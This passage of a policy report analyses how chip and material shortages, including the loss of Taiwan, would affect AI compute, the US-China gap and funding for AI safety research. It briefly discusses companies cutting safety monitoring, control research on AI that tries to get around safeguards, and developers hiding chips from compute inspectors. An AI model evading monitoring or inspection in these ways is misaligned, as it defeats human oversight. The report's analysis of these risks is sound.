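| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

The ranking at the top is uncertain, since the plausible range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

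OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, but they wouldn't lose access to it in a brief shortage. AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year rental contracts, according to SemiAnalysis, and a single deal often covers tens of thousands of chips. The two companies would instead lose planned growth. OpenAI, for example, committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

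A halt in deliveries favours companies that already have many chips over companies that have many on order. Suppose one company runs a million chips, and a rival runs 100,000 but expects another 900,000 within six months. The rival would catch up if the deliveries arrived, but a halt would leave the first company with ten times as much compute.

Companies that rent by the hour or the year are in the weakest position. By March 2026, hourly rentals of every type of Nvidia chip had sold out, and customers had booked all capacity due to open before late summer. Some cloud companies wanted more than 20% of a contract's value in advance. Prices kept rising in the autumn, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, and Sarı (2026) in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

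| What the customer rents | Earlier price per chip-hour | Later price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | 38% |
| H100, prepaid block at AWS (IntuitionLabs) | $5.19, August 2026 | $5.97, October 2026 | 15% |
| H100, Runpod (IntuitionLabs) | $3.29, August 2026 | $3.99, October 2026 | 21% |
| Chips released in 2020–2023, median list price (Sarı) | $1.35, October 2024 | $1.60, November 2026 | 19% |
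| Chips released since 2024, median list price (Sarı) | $2.12, October 2024 | $5.45, November 2026 | 157% |

At the one-year contract prices, a budget that paid for 100 H100s in October 2025 paid for only 72 five months later. SemiAnalysis helps clients find chips to rent, so it has some reason to stress how scarce they are, but list prices also rose. Sarı's last row probably overstates the increase because the mix of chips on offer changed, but list prices can understate a shortage when no chips are left to rent at those prices.

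The leading developers could also take compute from other users. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI. If the leading developers used 40% of it and acquired the rest, their compute would grow 2.5 times. At the rate of doubling every six months assumed earlier, that would replace only about eight months of normal growth. Taking all of it would also require Google and Meta to switch off profitable advertising systems, so the amount actually available is much smaller.

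Some owners may prefer to rent out their chips. SpaceX already rents part of its compute to Anthropic and Google, and higher rents would make renting out chips more attractive to any owner whose own models are behind. But renting from a competitor is risky, because if Anthropic's contracts with Google ended during a long shortage, Google could keep the chips for its own developers.

### Would China fall further behind?

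China has much less compute to begin with. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of compute at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

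Chinese companies make up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Most of those chips also come from TSMC, and the US government can press their owners to cut off Chinese customers.

Losing Taiwan would reduce American chip supplies more than Chinese ones. If Nvidia's output fell by 85% and Huawei's stayed the same, Nvidia would produce about four times as much compute as Huawei instead of 25 times as much.

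Installed compute would change more slowly. Suppose American companies have 10 units and Chinese companies have 1, and both normally double every six months, so they would receive another 10 units and 1 unit over the next six months. Suppose a war then holds American deliveries at 15% of that rate and Chinese deliveries at 50%, because half of China's new compute would have come from abroad. After two years, the Americans would have 16 units and the Chinese 3, so the American advantage would have shrunk from ten times to about five. If Chinese fabs also lost half their output for lack of foreign parts and service, the Americans would still have eight times as much compute.

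Measured in time, however, China would be further behind. In this example, American companies had 3 units about 10 months before the war, so China reaches that level 34 months after they did, compared with a lag of 20 months at the start of the war. The time lag matters more than the ratio for when China can train a model of a given size, but less for how many AI systems each country can run.

Shortages of some materials would hurt China more. It imports over 85% of its helium, and Qatar supplied more than half of those imports. In March Trivium China estimated that some Chinese fabs could run out within weeks, while leading chipmakers elsewhere in Asia might last up to six months. Trivium expected suppliers to come under pressure to serve hospitals, defence customers and China's "national champion" chipmakers before smaller fabs. The smaller fabs mostly make older chips for cars and household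 devices, so China's supply of AI chips might hardly change even if they had to stop production.

A Japanese ban on resist exports would be much more damaging. China can't buy EUV machines, so its most advanced fabs print their finest layers in several passes with deep ultraviolet light. Each pass needs more argon fluoride resist, which China gets almost entirely from Japan. Because its fabs don't use EUV, China would lose nothing directly if EUV parts and service disappeared, while TSMC, Samsung and Intel would gradually lose production.

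| Scenario | Gap between the United States and China | Gap between large and small AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Helium or neon shortage | Widens slightly, if at all | Little change while chip production continues |
| Japan stops selling resist to China | Widens after a few months | Little change outside China |
| Worldwide shortage of packaging film | Probably widens, if Japanese suppliers put Chinese buyers last | Widens |
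| China bans metal exports | Narrows slightly | Widens slightly |
| Loss of EUV parts and service | Narrows over several years | Widens |
| Loss of Taiwan | Narrows as a ratio but widens in months | Widens sharply |

American policy may affect China's position more than any shortage except one caused by the loss of Taiwan. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that in November 2026 Washington and American AI companies moved simultaneously against smuggled chips, overseas rentals and the use of American models' outputs for training. He expects the American lead of three to six months to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit.

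## Would AI safety work be hit first?

Some AI safety work would probably be hit first. Independent safety researchers who rent chips with fixed grants would lose compute early in a shortage. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a guaranteed supply. The largest safety teams work inside AI companies, where managers would decide how much compute the teams kept. No study has directly measured whether safety work loses compute before other AI work, so any answer rests on indirect evidence.

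### Where safety researchers get their compute

Safety teams in companies use their employer's chips without a contract for them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its compute, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, though that week may not be typical. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If half of that went to research and development, a 6% share for safety would be about $300 million for the quarter.

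University researchers have far less computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) at a time. The survey covered AI researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so they had no rented chips to lose if rental prices rose.

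Researchers who do need to rent compute have been struggling. Li Guoqi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in November 2026 that rents for high-end compute had risen by nearly 100% in a year and that compute was the institute's biggest problem (Sina's *AI时代科研有多贵*). In Australia, overstretched public supercomputers are pushing academics towards private facilities that may not suit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026). Neither account is specifically about safety research.

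Public programmes and company credits fill part of the gap. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot has offered researchers computing time and model access from government agencies and companies since 2024. *After the Award* (2026) lists the pilot alongside schemes run by OpenAI and Anthropic. American science agencies have also begun to let researchers use grants to pay for access to commercial models, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025).

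Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips (UK government, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). Researchers pay nothing, but the awards open to any AI project are small. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, enough to run four or five chips continuously. A larger call, reposted by Startup Networks, offered 50,000 to 1.4 million hours for fields such as nuclear fusion and medical research. Another UK government call listed fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials and defence. A safety project might qualify as fundamental research, but neither call listed safety as a priority.

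Non-profit groups and outside evaluators publish little about their compute. They typically combine short rentals with credits from AI companies. METR, for example, has used free model access and credits from the companies whose models it tests. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators inside the company and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. That would solve much of the evaluators' compute problem but make them more dependent on the company.

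The AI Security Institute is much better protected. It has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises it dedicated capacity, which it can allocate as it chooses. It has already used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (University of Bristol, *UK Sovereign AI*). Its weak point is access to models, because it has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

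| Who needs compute | How they get it | What happens if market prices double |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Internal allocation | No bill, but their chips could earn more from customers |
| Academics with their own chips | University purchase | Little until the chips need replacing |
| Academics on public clusters | Free awards, often for 3 to 12 months | Little at first, then more competition for awards |
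| Academics and non-profits that rent | Hourly or short contracts | Half as much compute, unless funders pay more |
| Outside evaluators | Company credits, some rental | Half as many tests if credits are fixed in dollars |
| AI Security Institute | Guaranteed public capacity | Little, apart from dearer access to commercial models |

An organisation can also protect its compute by cutting other spending. If compute prices doubled, a non-profit that spends a fifth of its budget on compute would need 20% more money to buy the same amount of compute. Without that money, it would have to cut its other spending by a quarter.

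### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never kept the promise and that company leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as quoted by Wccftech. OpenAI later said it was keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company.

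That dispute is hard to settle because the promise was vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI never said whether it meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year, roughly the growth Josh You estimates for its spending, 20% of the 2023 total would be about 7% of the total a year later, and 5% would be less than 2%. A summary on daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, says a New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%. The team may therefore have received roughly what the least generous reading implied, though its members evidently expected much more.

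This is the best historical evidence that safety teams lose out when chips are scarce, as they were in 2023 and 2024. But it concerns one team at OpenAI, whose leaders were also in conflict, and it doesn't show how often the company refused requests from its other researchers.

### Would companies cut safety research first?

Safety research is tempting to cut because it brings in little short-term revenue, but it uses too little compute for cutting it to solve a serious shortage. A companion paper to Gan's study of AI agreements, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), starts with a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. If that company lost 30% of its compute, cancelling all safety research would cover only a sixth of the loss, and the company would have to cut capability research or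 services to cover the rest.

However, the company could make such a small cut without outsiders noticing. It might also refuse to let safety research grow. In the paper's starting case, doubling the safety share would take a tenth of the compute used for capability research or a ninth of the compute used to serve customers. The teams doing that work would resist more strongly if they were already short of chips.

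Safety monitoring is a bigger target for cuts. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and said that its new monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Chips were already scarce, so this is evidence that companies don't always protect capability research. But with a 20% overhead, monitoring uses one chip in every six. Turning it off would let a company do 20% more other work with the same chips, which would become more tempting the longer a shortage lasted.

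A public commitment might make safety compute harder to cut. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety before AI scores 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That share is more than four times what Anthropic reported for July, even though Anthropic's figure counts only research and development compute. OpenAI's experience suggests that a commitment would need to specify what total the share is measured against and what work counts as safety.

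### Which safety work needs scarce chips?

The strongest reason to doubt that a shortage would stop safety work is that much of it needs little compute. Policy research needs almost none, and many useful experiments run on small models. Studies of AI research in general disagree about how much compute matters. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers using more compute tended to receive more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports that, for papers on language processing, more compute did not ensure greater impact. Citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, so neither result settles how much compute matters for safety work.

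Interpretability and control research can need much more compute. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they have to run it themselves. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight each. A typical academic with four GPUs couldn't load it. Control researchers test whether safeguards would work even if an AI tried to get around them, which can mean repeatedly running an agent for many hours.

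The table gives illustrative projects, priced at the $2.35 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis reported for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026.

| Project | GPU hours | Cost | Cost if prices double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research on a laptop | None | None | None |
| Small-model experiments on four GPUs for a month | 2,900 | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| Control tests: 100 tasks, ten 24-hour runs each, one GPU per run | 24,000 | $56,000 | $113,000 |
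| Interpretability on 16 GPUs for three months | 35,000 | $82,000 | $164,000 |

The small-model project would fit within UKRI's 10,000-hour award, but the control tests would use more than twice that amount. Doubled prices could therefore push independent researchers towards smaller models and shorter tests, even if they published as many papers as before. Their results would then be less informative about the systems that companies use.

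Evaluators often don't need their own chips because they can send requests to a company's model over the internet. They would still be exposed to higher prices, and the company could limit their requests when it was short of capacity. Running fewer trials would make the tests less precise but wouldn't stop them. Halving the number of trials makes the margin of error about 41% wider. Better methods can recover some of the lost precision. The AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its results are precise enough and spends more trials where they remain uncertain.

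### Would public clusters have room?

Public clusters would keep running if chip deliveries stopped, and they might fall behind other machines more slowly than usual. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers in the year to November 2026, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). It would probably have fallen less if fewer new machines had been built elsewhere.

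However, more people would want to use them. Researchers at 43 British universities ran 414 projects on the country's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, in its initial phase. Capacity was sufficient then, but Salmon reports that there were already signs in the official evaluation that demand was reaching the limits of capacity, partly because the government was also giving compute to start-ups. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, each successful company can receive up to 1 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI can supply at most about 48 million a year, so 48 awards of the maximum size would use a full year's capacity.

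National facilities meet just under a third of British academics' demand for advanced compute. If they met 30%, the commercial cloud met 20%, and half of the cloud users moved to the national facilities when prices rose, demand for those facilities would grow by a third. The government also says it will use them to respond to crises, including security threats. In a war, the AI Security Institute might benefit from that policy while university researchers lost computing time.

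A shortage would also delay new public machines. The UK government plans to spend over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold between 2025 and 2030. If chips took up most of that budget and their price doubled, the money would buy little more than half as much. Even without a shortage, the plan implies that public capacity would double about every 14 months, compared with the six months assumed earlier for the world's installed compute.

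### Would slower progress give safety researchers more time?

A chip shortage would delay dangerous capabilities as well as safety research, which could leave safety researchers better prepared. Gan's model allows a rough test. Safety knowledge, S, grows according to

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½ × (s/s₀)^½]

Here s is the share of compute spent on safety research, s₀ is its usual share of 5%, and σ is the normal rate of learning. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. Halving the safety share therefore slows learning by only 15%, and cutting it to zero slows learning by half. These numbers are assumptions.

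A six-month halt in chip deliveries adds 1.6 or 3.7 months to the model's 18-month run-up to AI that surpasses human scientists. The table shows how much more or less safety research would be complete by the end of the run-up, measured in months of work at the normal rate. The last two rows use a changed model, in which safety research needs compute growth to continue at its normal rate and learning slows with the square root of any shortfall.

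| Assumption | Deliveries return to their old path | Whole later path shifts six months |
|---|---|---|
| Safety keeps its 5% share | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Safety's share falls to 2.5% | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Safety keeps its share, but half of learning slows with total compute | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Safety keeps its share, but all learning slows with total compute | −1.2 | −1.8 |

The extra time therefore helps mainly if companies protect safety's share and much of the work needs little compute. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a shortage would also limit the size of the models that safety researchers have to study. But more safety knowledge doesn't guarantee lower risk, because in Gan's model slower progress means living longer with each generation of AI, which adds risk.

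### Would a shock make a slowdown easier to agree?

A chip shortage could make it easier for governments and companies to accept a negotiated slowdown, because they would already be giving up some progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that normally uses 66% of its compute for capability research. Under a slowdown, the company uses 20% for capability research and 51% for serving customers. If it instead lost 30% of its compute, it could keep all its other work going by cutting capability research by slightly less than half. An agreement that made its rivals do the same would let it keep serving its customers without falling behind.

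Slower chip growth could also make an agreement to pause capability research last longer. Gan models such a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that both continue safety research. Their installed compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later the country behind secretly restarted capability research, the faster it could catch up. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Detecting cheating in time therefore takes more and more monitoring. In the main example, the burden of monitoring outweighs the countries' gains from the agreement after month 18.9.

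If compute doubled every three months instead of six, that limit would come at month 10.9. Slower growth would delay it. If deliveries to both countries stopped for the first six months of the pause and all later deliveries also arrived six months late, the agreement could, by the model's logic, last until about month 25. If deliveries instead returned to their original schedule after the stoppage, the limit would move by less than a month. If both countries committed to the same level of safety research, the agreement in the main example would last until month 25.5, but governments short of chips might be less willing to make that commitment.

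An unequal shock could shorten an agreement instead. The model's limit moves from month 18.9 up to month 8 if the trailing country relies less on the leader's ideas and its own research is 27% as fast as the leader's instead of 13%. If the two countries have equal compute, no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of monitoring. Losing Taiwan's factories could narrow the American advantage in compute over China, which would bring the limit closer, while slower chip growth would push it back.

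The model also assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, and a war could change that preference. Governments at war would trust each other's declarations less and might see AI as a way to win. A country that expected its rival's chip supply to recover first would have a reason to use its own remaining compute quickly. A shortage caused by an earthquake would give governments fewer such reasons to race, so it is more likely than a war over Taiwan to help negotiations. A helium shortage that chipmakers absorb would probably have no political effect on AI.

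## What protects the supply, and at what cost?

Stockpiles and recycling protect chipmakers cheaply against the loss of a gas or chemical. They would help little in a war over Taiwan, when only factories elsewhere could replace the lost production. Those factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. Governments have spent much more on factories than on materials. Spreading production across more countries could also make it harder to control dangerous AI through the chip supply.

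### Comparing the remedies

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Works best against | Time to set up | Main cost | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | Short interruptions | Months, or years for a helium cavern | Money tied up, storage | Fabs and suppliers |
| Recycling | Partial cuts | 1–2 years | Equipment | Fabs |
| Second suppliers | Loss of one plant or country | Months to 2 years | Testing, smaller bulk discounts | Fabs |
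| New plants at home | Blockades and export bans | 3 years or more | Construction, dearer production | Taxpayers and chip buyers |
| Shared reserves among allies | Cuts that hit one member | Years of negotiation | Storage, reliance on the host | Governments |
| Reserved compute | Researchers losing access to chips | Months, if the chips exist | Rent the chips could have earned | Taxpayers |

A helium stockpile would be cheap to fill. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) gives a 2025 price of about $12 per cubic metre before surcharges. *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors* (McDermott and St. John, 2026) puts U.S. production that year at 81 million cubic metres, or 43% of the world's supply. If chipmakers use a quarter of the world's helium, a year's supply for the industry would cost about $565 million. Financing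 it at 5% interest would cost $28 million a year, excluding storage. TSMC earned that much in gross profit about every two hours in the second quarter of 2026. The low price also explains why large American users seldom recycle helium, although the U.S. Geological Survey notes that closed-loop systems are becoming more common.

New fabs cost far more, but they add little to the price of an accelerator. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost 5% to 20% more than Taiwanese ones. If a wafer costs $18,000 and provides the processors for 25 accelerators, paying 20% more for it would add $144 to the cost of each accelerator, which sells for $30,000 or more. Phone makers would find the same percentage increase harder to absorb.

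Sharing a reserve saves money only if its members don't all need it at once. Two countries of equal size that each want 60 days of cover could share a store large enough to supply one of them for 60 days, and each would pay half as much. If one event cut off both, as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did to Taiwan and South Korea, the store would last them 30 days. The country holding the store might also refuse to export the material.

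Reserved compute can keep independent safety research going, though it doesn't increase the supply of chips. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, 1,000 H100s would cost about $21 million a year, enough for 365 projects the size of the control tests described earlier. The contract would have to guarantee a set number of GPU-hours, because a fixed budget buys less when prices rise.

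### Why companies hold too little in reserve

A company compares the cost of extra stock with its own losses in a shortage, and leaves out most of its customers' losses. The stock is worth buying for the company if

p × π > c

where p is the yearly chance that the stock will prevent a stoppage, π is the profit it would save and c is its yearly cost. It is worth having for society if

p × (π + b) > c

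where b is what everyone else would lose. For example, if p is 1%, π is $100 million, b is $300 million and c is $2 million, the stock brings the company an expected $1 million a year, so it won't pay for it. Society would gain $4 million.

Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *The Law and Economics of Resilience*, call this gap the resilience externality. A chip factory that always delivers on time also helps phone buyers, its equipment suppliers and its rivals' customers, who face less competition for scarce chips. But a company that keeps producing in a shortage can also take customers from its rivals. The profit from doing so is partly a transfer from those rivals, so companies could in theory spend too much on reserves. Bloomfield and Gordon think underinvestment is more common but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence.

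TSMC would lose so much in a stoppage that it already has ample reason to store cheap gases. Underinvestment in protection is probably a bigger problem among small fabs and suppliers. *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) models suppliers that must build capacity before they know how much they will sell. They build too little because spare capacity lowers prices, which passes part of the benefit to customers, and because shortages let them charge more. If an industry-wide shortfall of 10% doubles the price, suppliers' revenue rises by 80%. A supplier that runs short alone doesn't get this gain, because its customers can buy elsewhere.

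Capponi and colleagues suggest subsidising capacity, promoting competition and encouraging advance orders. Nvidia and the large cloud companies already reserve substrate capacity years ahead, so the strongest buyers can solve part of the problem without a subsidy, but small chipmakers can't easily do the same.

Economists disagree about how much governments should do to protect supply. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) finds that companies acting separately often create fragile networks that a central planner would never choose. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) finds that moderate extra stocks can have outsized benefits once they pass a threshold. But *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) shows that private spending on resilience can also be excessive, depending on how demand responds to prices.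 All three results are theoretical, and none estimates how much of any chip material to stockpile.

Other manufacturers can sometimes replace a lost supply. Like Moll and colleagues, Calvó López and Golub argue in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that whole economies adapt better than single companies. When a fire stopped production of a Toyota brake valve in 1997, 36 new manufacturers helped restart the carmaker's production within five days, according to Bloomfield and Gordon. But after Japan's 2011 earthquake, American subsidiaries of Japanese companies found almost no substitutes for Japanese parts, and their output fell about as much as their imports. A manufacturer from another industry, such as a sewing-machine maker, could produce brake valves but not EUV resist.

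### What can't be stored for long

Resist and build-up film expire within months, and liquid helium boils away within weeks unless suppliers can pump it into a cavern as gas. Even a stock that fits within the shelf life has a drawback, because the fab ends up using older material. If a fab keeps four months of resist and uses the oldest first, every bottle is about four months old when it reaches a wafer.

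Finished chips keep for years, but storing accelerators would be expensive insurance. An owner who stored an H100 for a year from March 2026 would have given up about $20,600 in rent. It makes more sense to store durable ingredients, spare machine parts and cheap components whose shortage could delay production of an expensive product.

### What governments are doing

On 23 October 2026 the US government listed helium as a critical material under the Energy Act of 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Energy Department Finalizes Critical Materials List* reports that the department had left helium out three years earlier because its analysis excluded materials that don't end up in the product. That rule made little sense for supply security, because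 a helium shortage can stop a fab even though the gas never becomes part of a chip.

The listing makes more federal financing available to helium producers and increases government monitoring. The list also guides research priorities and eligibility for the 48C manufacturing tax credit, according to the Federal Register (2023). But the government had already allocated the credit's $10 billion by January 2025, so new helium plants will probably get little from it. The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Critical Materials and Minerals* lists funding calls of up to $500 million in March 2026 and $69 million in April. Both came before the listing, so helium producers will probably have to wait for later calls.

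The October announcement created no new reserve and set aside no money specifically for helium. A listing alone doesn't fix the limited refining capacity and slow permits that, according to the announcement, hold back American production.

The United States used to have a public helium reserve. Congress started the federal helium programme in 1925 for defence and ordered its sale in 2013. The industrial gas company Messer bought the system in June 2024, and the Treasury received $460 million, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM Helium System sale provides $460 million to U.S. Treasury* (2024). The sale didn't include the privately owned unit that purifies the gas. That unit's lease ended in August 2024 without a new agreement, and Messer needed a court's permission to keep running it, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025). With the sale,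 the government lost its simplest way to decide who would get the reserve's helium in an emergency.

American chip subsidies have gone mostly to fabs, with smaller awards for materials. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the government awarded up to $406 million to GlobalWafers for silicon wafers and up to $325 million to Hemlock Semiconductor for the purified silicon used to make wafers. The second Trump administration has instead bought shares in companies such as Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials. It has also moved towards controlling scrap. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination* (2026), published in August, makes the finding that the Defense Production Act requires before the government can ration recoverable critical minerals and materials.

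Other governments have concentrated on their own weak points:

- Japan subsidises chip materials under its 2022 economic security law. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought the resist maker JSR for about 900 billion yen, which gives the government influence over a leading supplier but doesn't add a second one.
- South Korea responded to Japan's 2019 export controls with a plan to spend about 7.8 trillion won over seven years on research into 100 materials, parts and machines.
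- Taiwan plans to raise its minimum stock of natural gas from 11 days to 14 in 2027. If it lost a quarter of its gas imports, 14 days of stock would last 56 days instead of 44.
- The European Union's 2023 Chips Act allows the European Commission to make subsidised plants fill priority orders in a crisis. In 2026 the Commission adopted a proposal for a second Chips Act, intended to make chip supply chains more resilient, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

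Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain. Its first members signed a declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the group included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026. Members promise to reduce excessive dependencies, including on China, according to Focus Taiwan.

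The group has produced few practical results. Critics call it unfocused and point out that its commitments aren't binding. Bean lists a training programme with Stanford University, a cargo-tracking project in Panama, a planned industrial park in the Philippines and an investment fund. None of these is a shared reserve of chip materials. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* names Qatar among the members, but Qatar still needs an open sea route to export its helium, which limits how much the group can protect supply.

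### Does a second supplier help?

Two suppliers give a fab much more time than one, provided they don't fail together. Take a fab with 60 days of stock that can cut its needs by 20% through recycling. If its only supplier fails, the stock lasts 75 days. If it buys equally from two suppliers and one fails, the stock lasts 200 days. But a fab with two suppliers will have trouble more often. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%, though the chance that both fail is only 0.25%. *Uncertainty of Supply Chains* (2024) finds that splitting orders also has a cost in normal times.

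Asian chipmakers' switch from Qatari to American helium in 2026 worked as an emergency measure, but it couldn't have replaced Qatar's supply for everyone. The United States exported 38 million cubic metres in 2025, according to McDermott and St. John, while Qatar normally exports about 62 million. To make up the whole loss, American exports would have had to reach 100 million, which is more than total US production, and US extraction plants were already at full capacity. Much of the helium that Asian chipmakers gained must therefore have come from stocks or from other users.

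American helium doesn't pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so switching to it probably made Asian chipmakers safer, even though it concentrated their supply in a new place. They would be safer still if they resumed buying some Qatari helium once exports recovered, instead of relying on one country again. Russia was a poor alternative because it restricted helium exports in April 2026. China is trying to secure more helium for chips, space launches and medical scanners, according to *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026).

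South Korea's switch away from Japanese hydrogen fluoride gave less protection, because its purifiers all depend heavily on Chinese raw material. *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024) finds that companies diversify too little when they can't see where their suppliers buy, and that a small increase in overlap between suppliers can cause much larger disruptions.

Mapping those suppliers is one of the cheapest remedies. The network equipment maker Cisco did this after Hurricane Katrina. Within 12 hours of the 2011 tsunami in Japan, it had identified more than 300 suppliers and 7,000 parts that the disaster affected, according to Bloomfield and Gordon. With a map, a buyer can start looking for a substitute for a lost chemical sooner, but still has to find one.

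### Would a safer supply chain be harder to govern?

Several proposals for controlling dangerous AI depend on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this concentration makes compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Governments could count accelerators as they leave a few factories and track who owns them. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips also save occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of its training. But a developer could still cheat by using chips the inspectors didn't know about.

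Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. If factories made the equivalent of 10 million H100s in a year and inspectors lost track of 1%, the missing 100,000 could carry out three training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time, each lasting about three months. Every additional chipmaker would make such errors more likely, particularly if its government refused inspections. Stockpiles would also weaken enforcement, because a country with a year's supply of materials and spare parts could ignore a supply cut for a year.

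On the other hand, a concentrated supply chain gives a few governments power that they may not use for safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Yet MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration in June 2026 that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Export controls also give China a reason to build its own suppliers, so the chokepoints may not last. A war over Taiwan would leave fewer new chips to count, but governments at war would be very unlikely to admit each other's inspectors.

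Adding suppliers conflicts with governance much less for materials than for machines and fabs. A helium supplier can't tell whether its gas will cool a wafer of AI processors or of car chips, so adding suppliers of helium, resist or quartz would make production safer and barely weaken governance. A second maker of EUV machines would weaken it far more, especially in a country outside any agreement.

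The number of fab sites matters less to inspectors than the number of owners and governments involved. TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan reduce the damage from a war over Taiwan, but one company could still report the output of all of them. Governments could make such reports a condition of subsidies for new plants. They could also track chips after production. Bean suggests that the Panama project's shipment data could help enforce export controls on AI chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed mandatory location verification for exported chips. None of these measures would cover the chips that China makes for itself, so a worldwide limit on AI training would need China's cooperation no matter how many suppliers other countries had.
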